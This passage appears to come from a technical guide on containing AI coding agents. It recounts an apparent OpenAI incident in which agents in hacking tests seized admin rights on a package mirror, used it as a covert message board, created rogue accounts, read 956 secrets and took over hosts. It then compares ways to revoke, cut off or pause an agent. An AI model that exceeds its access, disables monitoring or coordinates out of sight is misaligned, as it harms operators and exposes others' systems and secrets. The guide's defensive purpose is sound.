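Installing the security software inside the virtual machine restores some of that view until the agent gets root and switches it off. The software can still help if it reports regularly to another machine and the operator treats unexpected silence as an alarm. The broker's log is more trustworthy but covers only what passes through the broker, so it wouldn't show an agent searching its own disk for passwords. Airlock records some of this missing activity because the agent's files are on the broker's side. It logs every file the agent creates, renames or deletes, and summarises reads and writes, without software in the agent's machine.

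### The alerts that OpenAI received

OpenAI's security staff received three alerts about the agents' behaviour before they understood how serious it was.

On 27 June, the day after agents had made themselves administrators of the package mirror, a monitoring tool reported port scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found that agents were using the mirror as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

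The second alert followed the mirror's failure on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. They rebuilt the mirror, and two days later the hacking tests resumed with the same agents that had attacked it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

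The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the last of the break-ins at Hugging Face. It was for unusual requests to the cloud's identity system from accounts linked to the mirror. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took over the mirror's host at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

The monitoring tools had therefore detected suspicious activity each time, and on 27 June the responders had identified its source. But they had no rule requiring them to stop an agent when they saw such activity from it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

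OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, they would have paused the tests after the 12:03 alert, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically when nobody responds.

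OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, but the company now knows what to look for, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. A small team running a coding agent probably has nobody on call at night, so it is safer to stop the agent automatically at a few signs chosen in advance, such as a port scan or the use of a decoy.

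### Ways to stop an agent

An operator can revoke the agent's identity at the broker, cut its network route, or stop its machine.

| Method | When it takes effect | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the identity | When the broker next checks permissions | Requests until that check, and work on the agent host |
| Cut the route to the broker | When the firewall applies the new rule | Connections already open, on some firewalls, and work on the agent host |
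| Pause or switch off the machine | When the hypervisor or provider carries out the command | Only what the agent has already started elsewhere |

Revoking the identity is the most selective method, because other agents keep working. In Cowork, for instance, the virtual machine has its own session token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's. But revocation may be slow to take effect. Infisical's agent proxy keeps permissions and credentials in memory and checks them every 60 seconds by default. A script that deletes branches at five requests a second could send about 300 more requests before the next check. Operators can shorten the interval, but this puts more load on the server that stores the secrets.

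Withdrawing only an agent's permission to use a credential may not cut off its network access, because Infisical's proxy by default still forwards requests without the credential.

Cutting the route blocks all new requests regardless of the broker's settings, and it is the better choice if the broker may be compromised. Since some firewalls leave existing connections open, the operator should also close the agent's connections at the broker. Tracekit Box closes these connections first whenever it stops a job, so that it can't add a secret to a request while the machine shuts down.

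Only stopping the virtual machine prevents the agent from deleting evidence on it. Pausing the machine preserves its memory for investigators, which switching it off would erase. Tracekit Box's signer can order either one. The program that manages the virtual machine checks for these orders every 2 seconds during the first minute and every 15 seconds after that. After the first minute, an agent making five requests a second could therefore make up to 75 more before the program receives the order.

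In an emergency, the operator should cut the route first, then pause the machine and revoke the identity. The agent may have left things running elsewhere, such as a test on GitHub's servers. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down every job using that family of models, but they then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. An operator with several agents therefore needs a current list of those agents and the identities they use.

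The acceptance test should include a rehearsal of cutting off an agent. While a harmless script sends five requests a second through the broker, the operator revokes the script's identity and counts how many more requests succeed. Repeating this with the firewall rule and the pause command shows how long each method actually takes to stop the requests.
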